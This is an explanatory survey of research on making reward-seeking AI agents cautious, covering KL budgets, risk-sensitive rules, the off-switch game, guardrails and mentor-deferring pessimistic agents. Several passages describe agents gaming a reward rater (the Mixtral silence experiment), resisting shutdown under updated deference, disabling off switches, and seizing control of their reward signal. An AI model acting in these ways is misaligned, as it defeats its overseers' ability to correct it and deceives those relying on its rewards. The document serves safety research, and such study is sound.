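An imitator is only as capable as its mentor, so developers often want an agent that pursues rewards while staying close to human behaviour. A common method trains the agent by reinforcement learning and penalises it for straying from a base model that has learned to imitate people. Developers usually measure how far it strays by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. If an agent always does something that the base model would do with probability q, the KL divergence is ln(1/q). A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the agent always do something that the base model would do only 1 time in 22,000, and a limit of 20 nats raises that to 1 time in 485 million.

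In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that such a budget can fail in new situations. They assume that the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the human and gives shorter programs more prior weight. For each model of the human, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event occurs, then pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible. The event might be the first time an action would send an email to the White House.

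The twin's program is Δ bits longer than the original's, where Δ covers a description of the reward and the event, a number related to how much reward the twin aims for, and a small constant. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data about the human can separate them. If Δ is 20, the twins hold about a millionth of the total weight when the event happens. The agent can then adopt their behaviour for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, even if the human would never behave that way.

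More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result is a problem only if very high reward is itself dangerous, for example because an agent can get it by taking control of its own reward signal. The researchers assume this without proving it.

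They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an older open language model. Mixtral served as both the base model and the student in a conversation where the agent played the teacher. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic rater. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the silence and needed almost none to maintain it. With 10 nats, it established the silence only some of the time. An automated judge preferred the base model's conversations to the agent's in 85 per cent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 per cent at 20.

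Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, although the same budget then allowed less divergence per word. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent had moved further from the people whose text trained Mixtral than from Mixtral itself. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence was simple and earned high reward, but the proof requires behavior that is simple because it earns high reward. Both the model and its training were also too weak to show the full failure.

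An ordinary imitator that is uncertain about a new situation gives many strange actions a small probability, which can be enough for a reward-seeking agent to take them. The paper's remedy is to use the imitator that asks for help as the base model. As long as the true model of the mentor stays among its leading ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor would. Limiting how far an agent can diverge from the imitator therefore limits its divergence from the mentor by the same amount, and rules out anything the mentor would never do, however large the limit is. The researchers sum this up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead make the reward-seeking agent itself averse to novel schemes.

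Nobody yet knows how to compute the asking imitator, or a trustworthy approximation of it, for a system as large as a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might stand in for the leading ones, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on this without a strong argument that the group covers all the main possibilities. The method would also hold back an agent whose best ideas would not occur to any person. And it carries over the mentor's mistakes, so if the people the agent learns from sometimes delete the wrong folder, the agent may do so too, without asking.

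## Explicit risk-sensitive decision rules

An explicit rule bases caution on the consequences of each action rather than on a mentor's example, so it could stop an agent from deleting a folder that a careless person would have deleted. But someone has to assign numbers to those consequences.

Suppose an agent is clearing a disk and comes to a directory that somebody may still need. Deleting it gains 1 unit if nobody needs it and loses 500 if somebody does. Asking the owner loses 0.2, and the agent then deletes the directory only if the owner has no use for it. Leaving it alone is worth 0. Let p be the probability that somebody needs the directory, and assume for now that the owner always answers correctly.

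### One directory under five formulas

The standard rule maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

For the directory this gives

EU(delete) = (1 − p) × 1 − 500p = 1 − 501p

EU(ask) = (1 − p) × 0.8 − 0.2p = 0.8 − p

EU(leave) = 0

Deleting is best when p is below 0.0004, asking is best between 0.0004 and 0.8, and leaving the directory alone is best above 0.8. The lower threshold is the penalty for asking divided by the loss from a wrong deletion, 0.2/500, which is the same ratio as in the smoke-detector principle. At p = 0.001 the directory is 99.9 per cent likely to be junk, but a risk-neutral agent still asks.

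The value of information explains why asking pays only in the middle of the range:

VOI = E[best utility available once the agent knows the answer] − best expected utility without the answer

If asking were free, the agent would delete only unneeded directories and gain 1 − p on average. Without asking, it can gain an average of 1 − 501p by deleting the directory or 0 by keeping it, and it takes the better option. The owner's answer is therefore worth 500p up to p = 1/501 (about 0.002) and 1 − p above that. At p = 0.0003 the answer is worth 0.15, less than the 0.2 lost by asking. At p = 0.002 it is worth almost 1. Above p = 0.8 it is again worth less than 0.2, because the owner will usually want to keep the directory.

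Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end of the range:

CVaR_α(action) = average utility over the worst share α of outcomes

If p = 0.0003 and α = 1 per cent, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes from deleting consists of 0.03 percentage points that lose 500 and 0.97 points that gain 1, for an average of −14.03. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes from asking averages 0.77. CVaR therefore favours asking, although expected utility favours deleting (0.850 against 0.800).

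When p is no larger than α, the CVaR of deleting is 1 − 501p/α and that of asking is 0.8 − p/α. These are the expected-utility formulas with p/α in place of p, so an agent that considers only the worst 1 per cent of outcomes behaves as if the danger were a hundred times more likely. It deletes only when p is below 0.000004. It also stops asking once p passes 0.008, because in the worst 1 per cent of cases the owner usually needs the directory and asking only loses 0.2 in utility. At p = 0.02 this agent leaves the directory alone without asking, although there is a 98 per cent chance that the owner would be happy to have it deleted. A strong aversion to bad outcomes can therefore make an agent consult people less.

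A worst-case rule deals with doubt about p itself. It scores each action under every model of the situation that the agent finds plausible and keeps the lowest score:

score(action) = minimum over plausible models m of EU_m(action)

The figure of 0.0003 might be an average over two models. The agent might assign 99 per cent probability to a model in which the directory is scratch space and p is 0.0001, and 1 per cent to a model in which the payroll system uses it and p is 0.0201. Under the payroll model, deleting scores −9.07 and asking scores 0.78, so the agent asks. Once a model is in the plausible set, its weight no longer matters, so the decision depends on which models the set includes.

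A cap on the probability of harm is cruder:

allow an action only if P(harm | action) ≤ C

At p = 0.0003, a cap of 0.001 permits the deletion and a cap of 0.0001 forbids it. The formula doesn't include the size of the loss, so the same cap applies to a directory that costs 2 to restore and to one that costs 50,000, unless someone sets a separate cap for each.

| Rule, at p = 0.0003 | Delete | Ask | Leave | Choice |
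|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0 | Delete |
| Average of the worst 1% | −14.03 | 0.77 | 0 | Ask |
| Worst of the two models | −9.07 | 0.78 | 0 | Ask |
| Expected utility with harm capped at 0.0001 | forbidden | 0.800 | 0 | Ask |

None of these formulas has a term for novelty. An odd file format or an unknown creator affects the decision only by changing p, the loss or the cost of asking.

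### Learning where to be careful

In the directory example, "ask" was a built-in option with a known penalty. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an agent could discover the careful option for itself. The agent learned from 60,000 images of handwritten digits and chose among eleven numbered actions. Ten actions each named a digit and earned a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh stood for asking for help and always earned 0.25, but the agent had no indication that this action was special. The team then showed it pictures of clothes and letters.

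The agent's beliefs about rewards came from 2,000 neural networks, each trained from a different random starting point. Their predictions were similar for digits but varied for boots, except for the eleventh action, whose reward had been the same whatever the picture showed. A procedure called k-of-N then built the agent's policy. It drew N networks at random, picked the k under which the current policy did worst, adjusted the policy to do better on those, and repeated this a hundred times. When k equals N, the procedure optimises the average reward. When N is large, it approximates optimising CVaR with a tail share of k/N, so 1-of-20 corresponds roughly to the worst 5 per cent.

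Suppose three networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for labeling an image of a boot as a seven, and asking for help earns 0.25. An agent that goes by the average prediction, 0.33, would choose the label, while a robust agent, which goes by the worst prediction, would ask for help.

When the team computed a separate policy for each picture, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help with 89 per cent of the clothes and 68 per cent of the letters, respectively 46 and 69 times as often as agents that each relied on a single network. The letters it answered without help were mostly ones that look like digits, such as o, s and z. On real digits it asked for help only 2 per cent of the time, and every agent's accuracy stayed between 96 and 99 per cent. When the team computed one policy for all the new pictures, the agent asked for help with only 29 per cent of the clothes and 6 per cent of the letters,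 because the procedure then picked networks that were bad on average over thousands of pictures.

The cautious option was less obvious in other tasks. In one, agents could not ask for help. Naming digit a correctly gave a reward of a + 1, and naming it wrongly gave a penalty of (a + 2)/9. For an agent guessing at random, every action has an expected reward of −0.1, but the penalty is 0.22 for a wrong "zero" and 1.22 for a wrong "nine". When shown clothes instead of digits, the robust agents shifted towards the low numbers. In another task, asking for help was useful only when a signal in the input showed that help was available. The robust agents never asked when it was unavailable, and when it was available they asked far more often about clothes than about digits.

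The last task was a simple driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, so the agents had no evidence that hitting one on the road was bad. Afterwards, obstacles appeared on the road as well. Agents that optimised the average prediction almost always drove at full speed. The more robust agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their networks predicted that the penalty from the ditch would also apply on the road.

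A further experiment suggests that disagreement among networks isn't just a measure of novelty, even though they disagree most about pictures unlike the training data. The team repeated the digit task with slightly noisy rewards and only 1 per cent of the training images. The clothes were as unfamiliar as before, but making the agent more robust no longer made it ask, because it hadn't seen enough to learn that asking reliably brings a reward. With 10 per cent of the images the effect returned, and was even stronger than with all of them. So the agent had to know of something safe to do, as unfamiliarity alone wasn't enough to make it ask.

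The method is very different from how a language-model agent works. Mohammedalamen and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world and is unsure only about rewards, and their procedure keeps a separate entry for every state.

### Deferring because people know something the agent doesn't

In the digit task the researchers fixed what asking was worth. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derived it from the agent's doubt about what people want. A robot has an action in mind that is worth U to a person. The person knows U and the robot doesn't, although the robot's whole aim is to make U as high as it can. It can act at once, bypassing any off switch. It can switch itself off, for 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the person then either lets it proceed or switches it off. What the robot gains by waiting, compared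 with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. A rational person allows it exactly when U is not negative, and the formula becomes

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

Δ can't be negative, so the robot never gains by disabling the switch. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, it strictly prefers to wait. For the directory, Δ is the smaller of 1 − p and 500p, which is the value of information worked out above. Under this account, a robot has the same reason to leave its off switch alone as to ask before deleting, namely that the person may prevent a mistake.

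The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes surer. It also depends on the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible person with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1 the person would catch practically every harmful deletion but would also block 27 per cent of the harmless ones, which are worth only 1 each. At p = 0.0003 that takes Δ from +0.15 to −0.12, and the robot does better by not consulting the person at all. Sometimes this is right. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the general result is

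Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to U, and a correction occurs when the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is favoured more when the robot is more uncertain and when the person's decision responds more strongly to U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person is fallible and the robot estimates U from what they communicate, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

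In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced what it achieved, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The best-known objection is that this kind of deference does not last. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) points out that a real robot would have to learn preferences from people's behaviour, and the more it learns, the less it needs to ask. The article *updated deference* considers an AI that is unsure which of several utility functions is the true one. Once it has learned everything it can from watching people, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown even now, so that it can finish learning and then act on its final conclusion. Uncertainty that no observation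 could resolve doesn't preserve deference, because the AI averages over the remaining possibilities and acts on the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. The person is the only source of information in their game, and a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide.

Owners often want an agent to ask less about deleting directories as it learns. An agent that has heard "yes, delete it" about five hundred build folders should stop asking about them. This becomes a problem if the agent learns the wrong preferences. In a discussion of the post *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, one participant wrote that designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers want corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness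 to accept correction, because they don't expect to find such a procedure. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises the same worry by considering robots whose models of human reward contain errors. Such a robot may see nothing useful in a person's objection. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference, so it sees only a downside in being overridden. The proof in the off-switch game still holds, but it offers the least protection against confident mistakes.

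### How the threat of ruin changes the sums

An agent can end up with an attitude to risk that nobody gave it. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents with a budget b that rises and falls with their rewards. An agent whose budget reaches zero has to stop. It can't lose more than it has, so the reward R that it experiences is

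R̃ = max(−b, R)

Losses beyond the budget carry no penalty for the agent, which encourages it to gamble, but stopping forfeits all future rewards, which encourages caution. Which effect is stronger depends on the budget and the time left.

In one example, an assistant serves a user who will leave when their patience runs out. Asking for more detail gains 1 for certain. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. With one round left and a patience budget of 10, neither answer can lose the assistant more than 10. Its averages become 1 for asking, 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it picks the detailed answer, which is the most likely to cause a disaster. With a small budget and many rounds left, it asks for more detail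 and slowly builds goodwill. With a large budget, it gives the moderate answer, as the user would want.

The same thing happens with the directory. Give the agent a budget of 10 and no further tasks, and the loss of 500 shrinks to 10. It then deletes without asking whenever p is below 0.02, a threshold fifty times too high for the owner, who bears the full loss. Now let V be the value to the agent of the tasks it would do later if it survived. The threshold becomes

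p < 0.2 / (10 + V)

The agent's threshold matches the owner's at V = 490, but at V = 9,990 the agent is twenty times more cautious than the owner would like. Threatening to shut an agent down for mistakes can therefore make it reckless near the end of a job and too cautious at the start.

Raising the penalty doesn't fix the agent's recklessness, because the budget caps how much the agent can lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer can instead raise the reward for an action that shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one, if such an action exists. Giving the agent a longer horizon also helps.

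They tried a small version on five language models. Each model had 1 dollar and chose between a silver coin that always paid 1 dollar and a golden coin that was equally likely to win or lose 10 dollars. Running out of money ended the game. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final balance of 6.88 dollars, against 6.50 for silver. In that game, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when the prompt encouraged long reasoning and silver when it asked for little reasoning. The two non-reasoning models chose silver. Over ten rounds, all five chose silver. The researchers make no statistical claim, and the models are well out of date. The prompts asked for maximum expected returns, so gold was a correct answer over three rounds. A model that loses 10 dollars when it has only 1 leaves 9 dollars unpaid, and choosing gold is a problem only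 if somebody else has to cover that debt.

### Whose attitude to risk the rule should encode

A designer who picks a tail share, a harm cap or a budget is choosing an attitude to risk on somebody's behalf. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses three bets to illustrate how much expected utility leaves out. One coin toss wins 10 or loses 1. Another wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. A lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1. All three have an expected utility of 4.5, but hardly anyone regards them as equivalent. Most people lean towards safety. In Holt and Laury's lottery experiments, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and 6 to 15 per cent were risk-seeking.

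Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two ways of thinking about an agent. A proxy, such as an assistant that answers email in somebody's name, acts in its user's place and should take risks as the user would. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to deliver good results, and the developer may fix its attitude to risk or keep it within limits. Part of the disagreement is over whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. If a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's pension on a wild bet and wins, the client has lost nothing if she cares only about money, but she has a complaint if she minds the gamble itself.

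Copying the user's attitude to risk has limits. A self-driving car shouldn't adopt the preferences of somebody who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. For decisions that affect several people, or somebody whose attitude to risk is unknown, the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes using the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. That seems right for deleting files on a shared disk. The user who wants the space may be relaxed about losing files, but an agent shouldn't rely on that user's tolerance for risk if the directory belongs to the payroll department.

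An agent will also be more timid if its designer applies the rule to each action separately rather than to the whole job. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a saver who plays safe with every single investment will very probably retire with much less. For one directory deletion at p = 0.0003, the average of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes is −14.03, which adds up to −14,030 over a thousand deletions. When the rule is applied once to a thousand independent deletions, that average is only about −200 in total, because the losses rarely coincide. Asking about all thousand scores about 798, so the rule still favours asking, but by a far smaller margin.

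### Where the numbers come from

The main objection to explicit rules is that they need estimates of probability and loss, which are least reliable in new situations. An agent that has deleted 1,000 directories of one kind without a complaint can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only values of p above about 0.003. Ruling out values above 0.0004 takes around 7,500 such deletions, and the agent has no record for a kind of directory it has never encountered. The loss is also a guess, and if it might be 5,000 instead of 500, the threshold for deleting falls from 0.0004 to 0.00004. CVaR has the same problem because it multiplies the agent's estimate of p by a hundred, so if the agent wrongly estimates p as zero, the result is still zero. A person who stops because something looks wrong needs none of these figures, which is the best argument for human-style caution over a formula.

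Worst-case rules are one way to address this problem, because they need a set of hypotheses that includes the truth rather than one correct value of p. While evidence is scarce, many hypotheses remain in the set and the highest estimate of harm among them stays high, so the agent is careful. As evidence rules out the bad hypotheses, the agent becomes freer to act.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn this into a theorem. They compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could go against that member. If the committee goes by whoever predicts the most harm, it can't underestimate the true risk. Since some theories fit better than others, the method considers only the leading ones, which it selects with the same α test as the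 imitator that asks for help. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any leading theory

A guardrail blocks an action when the right-hand side exceeds a cap C. In the directory example, the payroll model has 1 per cent of the belief. With α at 0.005, it counts as a leading theory and the bound is 0.0201. A cap of 0.001 therefore blocks the deletion, even though the average of 0.0003 is below the cap. With α at 0.05, the payroll model no longer counts as a leading theory, so the bound falls to 0.0001 and the guardrail allows the deletion.

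Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data drawn independently from a fixed source. It uses the single theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. The bound holds after enough data, but the proof does not specify how much is needed. They call the assumption of independent draws unrealistic. That assumption fails under distribution shift, when an agent most needs the bound.

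They tested both versions on a gambling machine with ten arms. A hidden pattern, one of 1,024 possibilities, determined how much each arm paid. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, so trying to earn more increased the risk of an explosion. They ran 10,000 games per setting, each lasting up to 25 pulls. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected very little and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. For the theorem to hold here with 95 per cent confidence, α has to be below 0.00005, which is at the end of the range where the agent earns the least reward.

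A guardrail that used the true pattern still allowed many explosions when C was 0.1, because C caps only the risk of each pull. Over 25 pulls at a 10 per cent risk each, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 per cent. Keeping the risk for a whole game below 1 per cent would take a cap of about 0.0004 per pull. An agent that performs thousands of actions a day would need a far smaller cap.

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is how to limit over-conservatism, since a simple theory that fits all the data may wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. They also ask how to compute the leading theories for a realistic system, and how to stop the agent that proposes actions from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

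Worst-case rules therefore answer part of the objection. They replace a precise probability with a list of theories, which is easier to supply but can still be wrong. If no theory on the list connects the directory with payroll, the risk bound will be low and the agent will delete the directory. The agent also needs a fallback that it knows is safe, which the digit-reading agents lacked when they had too little training. A longer list is less likely to omit a relevant theory but more likely to cause false alarms. Designs that include every computable world in the list are so pessimistic that they need a mentor to get anything done.

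## Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor in new situations

An explicit rule can make an agent cautious in new situations even if it has no term for novelty. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply a worst-case rule to an enormous list of possible worlds and let a mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do better. They are concerned with failures nobody has foreseen. Designers can forbid any bad outcome they can define, but in a complex world they would never define them all.

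Each item on the agent's list is a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward, between 0 and 1, it will receive, given the history so far and the next action. The list can include every world that a computer program could simulate. The agent gives more weight to models that predict well. At each step, it keeps the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and ignores the rest. It then follows the plan with the best worst-case reward across the models it kept.

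β is the pessimism setting. Suppose an agent that is clearing old files can carry on as usual or try a new clean-up script. The scores are average future rewards, with earlier rewards counting for more:

| World | Share of belief | Carry on as usual | New script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script works well | 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Script is slow | 7% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Script wipes the payroll | 3% | 0.6 | 0 |

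With β at 0.95, the agent considers only the top two worlds, where the script earns at least 0.7, so it runs the script. With β at 0.98, it considers all three, so the script's score drops to 0 and the agent carries on as usual. Cohen and Hutter don't set β at 1, and they cite tests by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the score that mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's worst-case score is 0.6, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers one time in ten. If every plan has a worst-case score of 0, the agent always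 defers.

In this design, the mentor takes the action rather than approving the agent's proposal. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise that a complicated sequence of steps ends in disaster, even though they would never take those steps by accident when acting alone.

### Why a pessimist keeps to precedent

The main theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Let E be any such event. The true world model has a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, every observation fits both models equally well, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction of the true model's weight. If β is high enough to include the twin, any plan that causes E scores 0. The agent then picks another plan or, if they all score 0, lets the mentor act.

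The twins that Cohen and colleagues described allowed an agent to misbehave after an unprecedented event. Here the agent treats the twin as a threat and avoids the event that would trigger it.

With w_E for the twin's starting weight, the theorem reads

probability that the agent is never the first to cause E ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E

The guarantee is only probabilistic because an unlucky run of observations can lower the weight of both the true model and its twin until β no longer covers the twin. The chance that this weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 per cent. So if the twin starts with a millionth of the agent's belief and the designers accept a 1 per cent chance of failure, β has to be 0.99999999.

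Designers don't have to define E, but they need to know an upper limit on how much computation it would take to recognise it. They also have to assume that the true world is on the agent's list. In a plainer forum post with the same title, Cohen's example of E is that everyone is probably about to be dead (michaelcohen, 2020). An action that leads to disaster much later counts as an event when the agent takes it, but if working out its consequences takes more computation than the world models can do, the theorem doesn't cover it.

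Cohen and Hutter also prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can do better than the mentor, unlike the imitators that hand back control when they are unsure. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is. For harder problems, they have only an informal argument that the agent can beat the mentor. An agent with β at 0.99 should exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and they suspect that people miss many of these.

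None of this establishes how long the agent needs before it starts acting. In the forum post, Cohen wrote that he wasn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting and is less likely to surpass people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the paper for a newsletter, took this to mean that a safe agent might always defer. The theorem rules that out for an agent that runs forever, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will be useful by the time its owner needs it.

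Cohen suspects that a much milder β would prevent some of the worst behaviour. Imagine that an agent receives its reward when an operator types a number. The agent might conclude that it earns reward by satisfying the operator, or whenever somebody presses the right keys. If it considered only the second explanation, it would expect a high reward for seizing the keyboard. A pessimist that takes both seriously scores this plan by the first explanation, under which the operator is unhappy and the reward is low. For this to work, both explanations must be among the agent's leading ones, but the agent doesn't need to consider a twin with a millionth of the belief. Cohen and Hutter don't regard the argument as settled.

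A reader of the forum version of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* called the agent an odd kind of conservative, because even extreme circumstances cannot make it take extreme action. The right response to an unprecedented emergency may also be unprecedented, and the mentor would have to make it.

### A punishment that never comes

Uncertainty alone doesn't make an agent careful. Shah gives the example of an agent that encounters lava for the first time and doesn't know whether it is good or bad. If the possible values average out to zero, the agent has no reason to walk around the lava. Judging the lava by its worst possible value solves this problem. The Golden Handcuffs agent, which Ebtekar and Cohen proposed in 2026, still uses the average but makes the bad possibilities it considers much worse.

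The agent's true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number such as 1,000. It considers every environment a program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses actions by expected reward. After a long run of good rewards, it is confident that familiar behaviour yields high rewards. It cannot be as confident about a new scheme, because some environments that fit its experience give a reward of −L from the moment the scheme begins.

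A mentor takes over when the predicted value of the agent's best plan is −1 or lower. If the agent assigns probability p to losing L at every step from now on, and could otherwise earn at most 1, then

predicted value ≤ (1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − (L + 1)p

With L at 1,000, the prediction falls to −1 by the time p is 0.2 per cent. Real rewards are never negative, so a prediction this low can come only from the agent's epistemic uncertainty. The trigger therefore responds to that uncertainty, even though its only input is predicted reward.

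An agent this pessimistic won't experiment, and it has good reason not to. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with their "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. No learning method can guarantee success without help, because the agent has to choose before it can learn.

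In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, the mentors do the exploring. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for about ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 0.99, the agent looks roughly a hundred steps ahead. At the millionth step it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a mentor-led stretch of about 230 steps, so mentors still act on most steps. By the billionth step they act on a little over a quarter of steps, and by the trillionth on between 4 and 5 per cent. A person couldn't supply that many actions, so with settings like these most of the mentoring would have to come from trusted software.

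The resulting guarantee concerns regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of its best mentor. At each step, the shortfall is the reward that mentor would get from then on minus the reward the agent will get. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) × ln T. This is slower than T, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. They assume that rewards in the true world are never negative and that the prior gives that world some weight w.

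The proof has three parts. A Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour converge on the truth, with a total squared error over all time of at most ln(1/w). Because mentors sometimes take over at random, their behaviour is part of the agent's own, so its predictions about the reward they would get also converge, though more slowly as takeovers become rarer. Once both sets of predictions are accurate, an agent that picks the plan that looks best can't do much worse than a mentor, apart from what it loses while exploring or deferring.

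The bound is far from practical. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99, w = 2^(−100) and a single mentor, it guarantees nothing until about 2 × 10²⁵ steps have passed. Before then, an agent could earn nothing where the mentor would earn the maximum and still satisfy the bound.

This kind of regret also compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already permanently destroyed the only copy of the payroll, a mentor starting from there would do no better, so the regret is zero. Plaut and colleagues make this objection to earlier guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's. They instead compare the agent with a mentor who makes every choice from the same starting point, and they prove that both the regret and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than time, even when some errors are irreparable.

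Their agent asks for help when its situation is too far from those it has experienced, so someone must supply a measure of distance under which nearby situations call for similar actions. The guarantee also weakens as situations take more numbers to describe. With n numbers, the regret bound over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the average regret per step that the bound permits takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

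### Novelty as a short instruction to stop

Golden Handcuffs doesn't need a measure of distance, because its prior already contains a notion of novelty. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. "The 700th exit" takes between 9 and 10 bits to specify, and a larger number takes more. "The first exit after the first bridge" takes the same few words however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because a driver who reaches that exit doesn't yet know that a bridge comes next.

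The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the start and halts at exactly that moment, without looking ahead. The first time an agent emails the White House has low stopping complexity, because a short program can wait for such an email and then halt. For the nth occurrence of an event E, the complexity is at most about K(E) + K(n), where K(E) and K(n) are the lengths of the shortest programs that recognise the event and produce the number n, respectively. An event therefore tends to lose its novelty only gradually as it recurs. The thousandth occurrence needs roughly 10 bits more than the first, plus some overhead.

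*Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) introduced stopping complexity while studying how to predict without statistical assumptions. It treats a law of nature as the set of observations that would refute it, which a program could watch for. The moment a simple law first fails has low stopping complexity. This would include the first time a shirt appears in the fridge, even though shirts are familiar, so the measure picks up some surprises as well as new things.

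Such moments are rare. Andreev and colleagues note that any history contains fewer than 2ⁿ moments with complexity below n bits. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs that short, and each can halt only once per history. For example, fewer than 1,024 of an agent's moments can have a complexity below 10 bits, however long it runs.

The measure can raise false alarms. Step 1,048,576 has a short description because the number is 2²⁰, so it counts as fairly novel even if nothing unusual happens. Every early step also has low complexity because its number is small. With a large enough L, the agent would defer at these steps too.

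### How the safety result works

Any world that fits the agent's experience so far can be combined with a second program that reads the same history. The combined world makes the same predictions as the original until the second program halts, then gives a reward of −L forever. Until that happens, it fits the agent's experience as well as the original does. The agent's prior includes every such combination, so at each moment the probability it assigns to permanent ruin is at least a fixed fraction of the chance that a randomly written program would halt at that moment. If the moment's stopping complexity is k, that chance is at least 2^(−k).

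An action that makes E happen for the first time leads to a moment whose complexity is at most K(E) plus a constant. Ruin then looks likely enough to push the action's predicted value down to −1, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

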